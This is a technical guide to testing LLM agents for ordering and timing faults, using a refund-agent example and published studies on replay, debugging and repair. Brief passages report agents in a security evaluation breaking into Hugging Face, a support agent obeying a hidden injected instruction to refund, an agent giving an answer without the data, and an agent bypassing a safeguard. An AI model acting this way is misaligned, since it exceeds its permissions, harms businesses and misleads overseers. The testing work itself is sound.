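Published detection rates for agents mostly concern faults other than ordering and timing. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a method that detected, on average, 28 of 32 agents with faulty instructions and 17 of 29 with faulty tools. In retail, it detected only 43% of the tool faults, partly because the agent often worked out the correct value from the context. An event-ordering fault could go undetected in the same way if the agent happens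 to reread a customer's order before paying.

Rates for planted ordering faults in agents are hard to find, and the RaceBench results for conventional programs may not carry over.

Past incidents provide more realistic faults, but hindsight can distort the result. Anyone who has read about the DynamoDB outage will put a badly delayed Enactor on the event list. To avoid this, someone who hasn't seen the incident reports should write the list from documents that existed before the incidents. A language model that helps with the list may have been trained on reports of public incidents, so private or very recent incidents are better.

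The tester should then report both the percentage of all incidents that the search reproduced and the percentage it reproduced among incidents whose necessary events were on the list. Suppose the list contains the necessary events for 9 of 12 incidents, and the search reproduces 7 of those 9. The two rates are 58% (7/12) and 78% (7/9). Here, improving the list could gain more than improving the search, because 3 incidents were missed due to gaps in the list and only 2 due to the search.

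### Finding events that nobody listed

None of the coverage measures can count an event that is missing from the list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from published records of failed runs. In 26 of 58 runs from one group, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The existing failure labels had no category for this.

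Wang and colleagues noticed the problem while examining a pilot sample of 20 runs, then searched the text of all 184 records for it. The 45% is a share of failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often such crashes happen in normal use.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after interacting in ways the test design did not cover.

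Production logs can help to extend the list in several ways:

- Identify every program that writes to a shared record, and add any that the simulation leaves out.
- Count all error codes and reasons for ending a run, and investigate those that match no listed event.
- Look for delays between two steps that are longer than any in the simulation.
- Sort real episodes into the same kinds as simulated ones, and read those whose kind never occurred in the simulation.
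- Read a random sample of complete episodes, including successful ones, because an automatic filter finds only what someone designed it to find.

Comparing a suspicious run with a normal one helps detect some types of fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested fault detection on 275 records with ten types of fault. Comparison with matching normal runs improved the detection of overfull model contexts by up to 55 percentage points, and also helped detect some delays and misrouted work. It did not help with faults that take judgement to recognise, such as an agent bypassing a safeguard.

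Two people can also list events separately and compare their lists. If one lists 20 events, the other lists 18, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18/12 = 30. Together they have listed 26, which suggests that about four are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar experience tend to overlook the same events.

### A stopping rule and a coverage statement

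The tolerable failure rate depends on the business. If a shop issues 200 refunds a day and accepts one double payment a month, its tolerable rate is 1 in 6,000. Showing that an agent meets this rate with ordinary random runs takes 18,000 episodes without a double payment, which cost $900 at $0.05 each.

Testers need fewer runs if they force the dangerous events to occur. Suppose the shop has fixed the double payment, and 300 runs with the credit forced between A1 and A3 are all clean. The failure rate when the credit falls there is then at most 1%. If that timing occurs once in 21,600 refunds, this path causes a double payment in at most about 1 in 2 million refunds. The tester has to repeat the calculation for every other path to a double payment.

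A tester could stop when all of these conditions hold:

1. Every class of orderings has had at least 14 runs.
2. The search has found at least 18 of 20 planted ordering faults.
3. The upper limit for every failure condition is below the rate the shop can tolerate.
4. In random runs from a fixed distribution, the estimated chance of a new kind of sequence is below 2%.
5. The latest month of production logs has added nothing to the event list.

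The tester should fix these thresholds and the number of random runs in advance, to avoid stopping at a lucky moment. If the budget runs out first, the tester should report the result as "inconclusive", which Bhardwaj's package also allows. In one of its examples, an agent must pass at least 85% of runs and passes 45 of 50. The 95% interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes the 85% threshold, so the result is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end rises above 85% and the agent passes.

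For the repaired refund agent, a coverage statement could read:

> We tested version 2.4 of the agent from 1 to 5 October 2026. The event list has eight kinds of event and draws on two independent lists and the September logs. We ran all 27 classes of orderings 14 times each without a failure. The classes assume that the agent learns of events only by reading records. The search found 18 of 20 planted ordering faults, and the two it missed each needed three constraints. We also ran 2,000 random runs with event times from the September logs, and none failed. With event times like these, each failure condition should occur in at most 0.15% of episodes. The estimated chance of a new kind of sequence is 1.5%. We then ran 300 episodes with a credit forced between the reading and the payment, and 300 with a lost payment response, all without a failure. Given how often these events occur, we estimate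 that the two paths together cause a double payment in at most about 1 in 10,000 refunds. We did not test outages that affect several services at once, more than two agents working on one order, or events missing from the list.

The shop has to repeat the runs after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, but it can reuse the event list and the planted faults.

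## Explaining a failing run and testing the repair

A search produces a recorded run that met a failure condition, often along with dozens of events that had nothing to do with the failure. Turning that recording into a repair takes six steps:

1. Repeat the run to confirm that the failure recurs.
2. Remove events until only the necessary ones remain.
3. Find the step that decided the outcome.
4. Check that the sequence can happen in the real system.
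5. Repair the fault.
6. Search again, because the repair may have created new failure sequences.

### Removing events when the agent is random

For ordinary programs, a method called delta debugging automates the second step. It splits the failing input into parts, tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. If none does, it splits the input more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear.

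Delta debugging runs each candidate once, which is not enough for an agent whose behavior varies between runs. If a double payment occurs in 30% of runs and the tester removes an irrelevant event, there is a 70% chance that the next run has no double payment. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the event was necessary for the failure. The tester therefore has to judge each removal by the failure rate over repeated runs.

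Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted the method to simulated machines that behave differently from run to run. Their basic version works as follows:

1. Group the original run's failures by type and choose the most common type, so that a different failure doesn't count as a match.
2. Cut off everything after the failure.
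3. Keep the half of the remaining input closest to the failure, and run it 30 times.
4. Use statistical tests to compare how often the failure occurs and whether it has the same characteristics as before.
5. If the failures match, halve the input again. If not, put back some of what the last cut removed.

A faster version tries each candidate once and moves on if the failure appears. It does the 30 runs only when the failure doesn't appear, and before accepting a final result.

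The researchers tested both on an elevator control program, using recorded days with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers, and on a small robot driving around three simulated racing circuits. The shortened inputs reproduced the failures more reliably than the originals. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate for the robot was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that random variation has more opportunities to change the system's behavior during a long run. Selection could also explain some of the increase, since the program keeps only candidates that failed often enough.

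Neither system contained a language model. In an agent, keeping only the last part of a run could remove the outdated reading that caused a double payment many steps later, so removing external events one at a time is safer. Removing a message also changes the text the model reads at every later step, so even an event unrelated to the payment may affect the failure rate.

### A double refund that recurs in 6 of 20 runs

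Suppose a search finds a run in which the payment response gets lost, the customer complains about the wait, and the agent issues the refund again. The tester repeats the run 20 times with the same events, and 6 runs end in a double refund. When the tester removes the complaint, the double refund occurs in 1 of 20 runs.

The one failure without the complaint shows that the complaint isn't necessary, if the payment records show the same kind of double refund. But the results don't establish that the complaint makes the failure more likely. If it had no effect, chance would split the seven failures at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the failure rate are also wide, at 12% to 54% with the complaint and 0.1% to 25% without it.

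Telling 30% from 5% takes about 33 runs per version, by the formula from the screening test. The tester should use new runs for this, especially if they tried removing several events and the complaint stood out for its large effect.

Even a confirmed difference wouldn't explain how the complaint affects the run. It might make the agent more likely to retry, or it might add a model call that delays everything after it. Replacing the complaint with a neutral message of similar length, sent at the same moment, would help distinguish these explanations.

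Even if none of the 20 runs without the complaint had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 14%. A tester can never fully prove that an event is necessary by counting clean runs, though one failure without the event proves that it is unnecessary.

If the complaint raises the failure rate, the tester should keep it in the shortened run, because a more frequent failure takes fewer runs to study. *Black-Box Bug-Amplification for Multithreaded Software* (2025) goes further by varying a program's inputs to make a rare failure more common before debugging starts. It also warns that even light logging can change a program's timing enough to hide or cause a failure. A simulated clock avoids this problem as long as logging takes no simulated time.

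### Finding the step that decided the outcome

The step that causes the harm may come after the step that made it likely. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey and then calls the refund tool, so blaming the tool call would miss the decision that led to it.

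Shah's software branches the recorded run many times at a chosen step, starting with a new reply from the model, and measures how often the continuations still end badly. For the refund with a lost response, the results might look like this:

| Step that the model repeats | Continuations with a double refund |
|---|---|
| Reading the order | 30% |
| Obtaining approval | 30% |
| Requesting the first payment | 30% |
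| Responding to the timeout | 30% |
| Confirming the refund to the customer | 100% |

The first four steps seem equally important because repeating any of them also gives the agent a new chance to respond to the timeout. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new reply still changes the outcome, which here is the response to the timeout. Changing the confirmation would be too late because the agent has already paid twice by then.

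Some failures require two bad decisions. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. Repeating the earlier step also repeats the later one, so the failure rate drops from 100% to 9%. Repeating only the later step lowers it to 30%. These reductions of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to 161, although repeating both steps lowers the rate by only 91.

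The software divides the credit by calculating Shapley values, which average each step's effect over cases where the other step stays fixed and cases where it doesn't. The exact values are 45.5 points for each step. The software estimated 44 and 45, with almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step. This confirms that the calculation works when the causes are known, but Shah's validation used constructed examples, and the demonstrations used simulated tools.

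The method can't identify any of the agent's choices as the cause of a failure if the agent would make the same ones every time. In the original double payment, repeating the first agent's replies changes nothing if that agent never rereads the order. The tester has to move the credit or replace the outdated order record with a current one, which Shah's software also allows. *DoVer* (2025) describes a related approach for teams of agents. It makes a small edit to test a suspected cause, reruns the episode from that point and scores the agents' progress.

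Asking a language model to read the transcript takes less computation but is less reliable. Shah cites an accuracy of about 14% for identifying the responsible step on the Who&When benchmark. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) lists results between 14% and 52% for this approach.

Testing all 40 steps of an episode with 30 continuations each takes 1,200 partial runs. Cha and colleagues trained a small conventional model to predict which events are worth testing first. On kinds of records it hadn't seen in training, its top five choices included 93% of the most influential events, compared with 73% for a simpler scoring formula. The records came mostly from question answering, arithmetic and similar tasks, so the model may do worse on conflicts between agents.

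### Checking that the sequence is possible

A simulator can force events into an order that the real shop doesn't allow. For example, a search that ignores durations could show a 15-minute approval expiring during a seven-second refund. This can't happen in an ordinary refund, but it can if an outage or a restart delays the payment.

The tester should write down the shortest and longest realistic gap between each pair of events, and check whether all the gaps can occur together. The tester should then try to reproduce the sequence on test copies of the real services. If a service prevents the sequence, the simulator needs correcting. The tester should still keep the sequence, because a change to the shop's settings, such as a one-minute approval, could make it possible.

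### Choosing a repair

*Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) cites an earlier finding that two patterns cover 97% of concurrency bugs other than deadlocks (programs waiting for each other forever). In an atomicity violation, another action interrupts steps that should have stayed together. The credit between the reading and the payment is an example, and locking may help. An order violation occurs when an action happens before something it depends on, such as sending live traffic to a database that doesn't exist yet. The program then has to wait until the database exists.

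The main repairs compare as follows:

| Repair | What it helps prevent | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for all responses | Decisions based on whichever response arrives first | Needs a time limit, and the fixed order can still influence the model |
| Rereading before acting | Payments based on an outdated record | The record can change again after the second reading |
| Locking | Two agents changing the same order at once | Every program has to respect the lock, and locks can expire |
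| Stable request identifiers | A second payment when the same request arrives again | Another agent's credit has a different identifier |
| Reconciliation after a crash | Uncertainty about whether a payment took effect | A pending payment can look like one that never happened |

Rereading the order reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the simulated shop, 4 seconds pass between A1 and A3. If the model rereads the order, thinks for 1.5 seconds and pays half a second later, the gap shrinks to 2 seconds. If conventional code rereads the order just before sending the payment, the gap shrinks to half a second, and a randomly timed credit has a 1 in 172,800 chance of falling in it. The gap disappears only if the payment service checks for earlier refunds and pays in one indivisible step, and all credits go through the same check.

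A stable identifier has to come from the agent's program, because a model might write a new one for each attempt. The program should create it once for each refund and save it before sending anything, so that it survives a restart.

The repair also has to match the fault. *AgentCheck* reran the same faults after adding various repairs to the weakest of its five agents, which used a Llama model. Automatic retries raised the agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, but no repair raised its score on outdated data above about 4. The timeout result doesn't show that retrying is safe for payments, because the pass rule required only that the agent acknowledge the problem without inventing an answer.

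### Testing interrupted tool actions

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint with test records from November 2026, has the most detailed comparison of repairs for interrupted tool calls. Xu injected ten types of fault into a program that runs an agent's tool calls. The faults included crashes before and after an action, lost responses, repeated requests and errors while saving evidence.

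The full version of the program had five safeguards:

- It rejected actions without valid authorization.
- It recorded each action in a ledger before sending it and again on completion.
- It gave each action a stable identifier, which the target system used to recognize repeats.
- After a crash, it checked the target system to find out whether the action had taken effect.
- It sealed the evidence of each action so that later tampering would be visible.

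Xu compared this version with three simpler ones and with three versions that each lacked one safeguard or group of safeguards. The inputs were 96 stored model responses from 24 constructed cases, so every version received the same requests. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux. A separate database recorded what actually happened at the target.

The main counts were the same on both platforms:

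| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorized action took effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 with no authorization check |
| An action took effect more than once after a crash or repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| An action took effect but the ledger had no final record | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger safeguards |
| The program recovered without help | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger safeguards |
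| After a crash, the program couldn't tell whether the action had taken effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

Preventing duplicates and recovering from a crash were separate problems. The versions without the ledger safeguards or without reconciliation produced no duplicates, because the target still detected repeated requests. But without reconciliation, the program couldn't determine whether an interrupted action had succeeded. A refund agent with this flaw would not pay any customer twice, but it might leave some waiting for refunds that it neither confirms nor sends.

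Xu later ran supplementary trials on lost and delayed responses, because the original trials had not directly confirmed that those faults occurred. Each simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. The simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a case change that the target accepted only from the expected starting state. The 66% is therefore the share of trials without that check, and does not measure how often duplicates occur in real use.

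The safeguards cut throughput to roughly one-seventh on both Windows and Linux. With no faults, the full version completed 3.0 actions per second on Windows and 41.9 on Linux, compared with 20.6 and 318.8 for the simplest version. A version that only checked authorization was as fast as the simplest one. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so errors in saving evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. A shop would have to decide whether to stop or continue when this happens.

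The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its data and code are not public. The target was a small database built for the study, and one person designed both the safeguards and the tests. The thousands of trials reuse 24 cases, so they are not independent observations, and the matching results on two platforms mainly show that the same program behaves consistently. The version without the ledger safeguards lacked four related features, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

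The stored responses also leave out a risk that a live model would add. After a timeout, a model might request a refund of $49 instead of $50, or use a different tool. The target has to match both requests to the same refund, even though their contents differ.

### Telling a repair from a lucky run

If an agent fails a task in 30% of runs, it still has a 70% chance of succeeding on the next run after a useless repair. Luan, Yu and colleagues studied this problem in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), using 200 web tasks and AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, three programs that coordinate teams of agents. All three used DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of 600 runs, 536 failed, and four people annotated the failures.

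Restarting a failed task from the beginning reproduced the same failure in 68.0% of attempts. Replaying the recorded steps up to the failure and then continuing live raised the reproduction rate to 80.8%. The improvement was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps and about 26 points when it covered at least nine, so replay should be most useful for long episodes.

The researchers then compared several ways of repairing the 536 failures:

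| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Ask the agents to reflect on their failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Add advice from a separate critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a random step and continue | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay to a suspicious step and add a specific instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again. Some successes also came without a real repair. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. In a restarted run, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general historical patterns because it hadn't found the required data.

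The targeted method did much better, but the results don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step and how much came from the added instruction. The method repaired individual runs, whereas a shop needs a change that keeps working for future refunds.

Chance also affects successful runs. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 runs that had originally succeeded, three times each, 39 of them failed at least once. A tester should therefore run the old and repaired versions equally often, from the same saved states and in mixed order. If the old version has also stopped failing, something other than the repair has changed.

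The number of clean runs needed to test a repair depends on how often the old version failed. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates that 99% confidence that a fix has had some effect requires 458 clean runs if the test used to fail 1% of the time, 44 at 10% and 13 at 30%. But if 6 of 20 runs failed, the observed rate is 30% while the true rate could be as low as 12%, which would require 37 clean runs. Shortening the failing run can help if the shorter version fails more often. If it fails 80% of the time, three clean runs are enough.

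These numbers show only that the repair had some effect. A repair that lowers the failure rate from 30% to 3% has a 67% chance of passing 13 runs in a row. It takes 152 runs without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 3%. *Stupid RCU Tricks*, an article on testing part of the Linux kernel, uses a 1,000-hour test because a fix that only reduced the failure rate tenfold would pass a ten-hour test about 37% of the time.

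### When a repair creates a new failure

Suppose the shop uses a lock to fix the original double-payment bug. The first agent locks the order before reading it and releases the lock after confirming the refund. The lock expires after five minutes so that a crashed agent can't block the order forever.

In the old failing run, the second agent tries to credit the order at 4 seconds. With the repair, it waits until the first agent has finished at 7 seconds, sees the refund and adds no credit. The test passes every time. But a refund that needs a supervisor can now fail in a new way:

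1. The first agent locks the order, reads it and asks the supervisor for approval.
2. After five minutes, the lock expires.
3. The second agent locks the order, sees no refund and credits it.
4. After ten minutes, the supervisor approves, and the first agent pays without checking its lock.

The old failing run can't reveal this because its approval takes half a second. One remedy is to number the locks and have the payment service reject any request with a number lower than that of the latest lock on that order. Rereading the order after the approval would also catch most cases.

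The lock's expiry belongs on the event list as an eighth event, which raises the number of orderings from 210 to 8!/4! = 1,680, or 1,344 if the lock can't expire before A1. The tester also has to try crashes while an agent holds the lock, and approval times just below and just above five minutes.

### Keeping the incident as a test

The old failing run is still useful for catching the same fault if it returns. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that turns a recorded incident into an automatic test. The test uses stored results for some steps and runs the others live with the new code. In one example, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent asked to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test sends that recorded request to the current version of the trading tool and checks that the tool blocks it.

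The benchmark contains six such incidents, each with a simulated model. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and harmless edits. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Their tests detected 51, while tests that used stored results for every step detected none, because they never ran the tools.

None of the 141 undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But no test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of them, because they did not change the tool's decision on the one recorded input. For example, a spending limit could be wrong for every other amount and still block the recorded trade.

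Chronicle is less suitable for ordering failures. It doesn't record simultaneous tool calls, and it checks how often each stored step occurs but not whether the sequence has changed. A repair that rereads the shop order would also stop the replay if those reads used stored results, because the recording contains only one. Saving the starting state and event schedule, then running the current agent live in the simulated shop, is better for these failures.

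After each repair, the tester should run the saved schedule repeatedly, then try moving each external event one position earlier and one position later. Next, the tester should run the full search with new random seeds and with the repair's own events added to the list. If the search finds another failing run, the tester starts again from the first step with that run.
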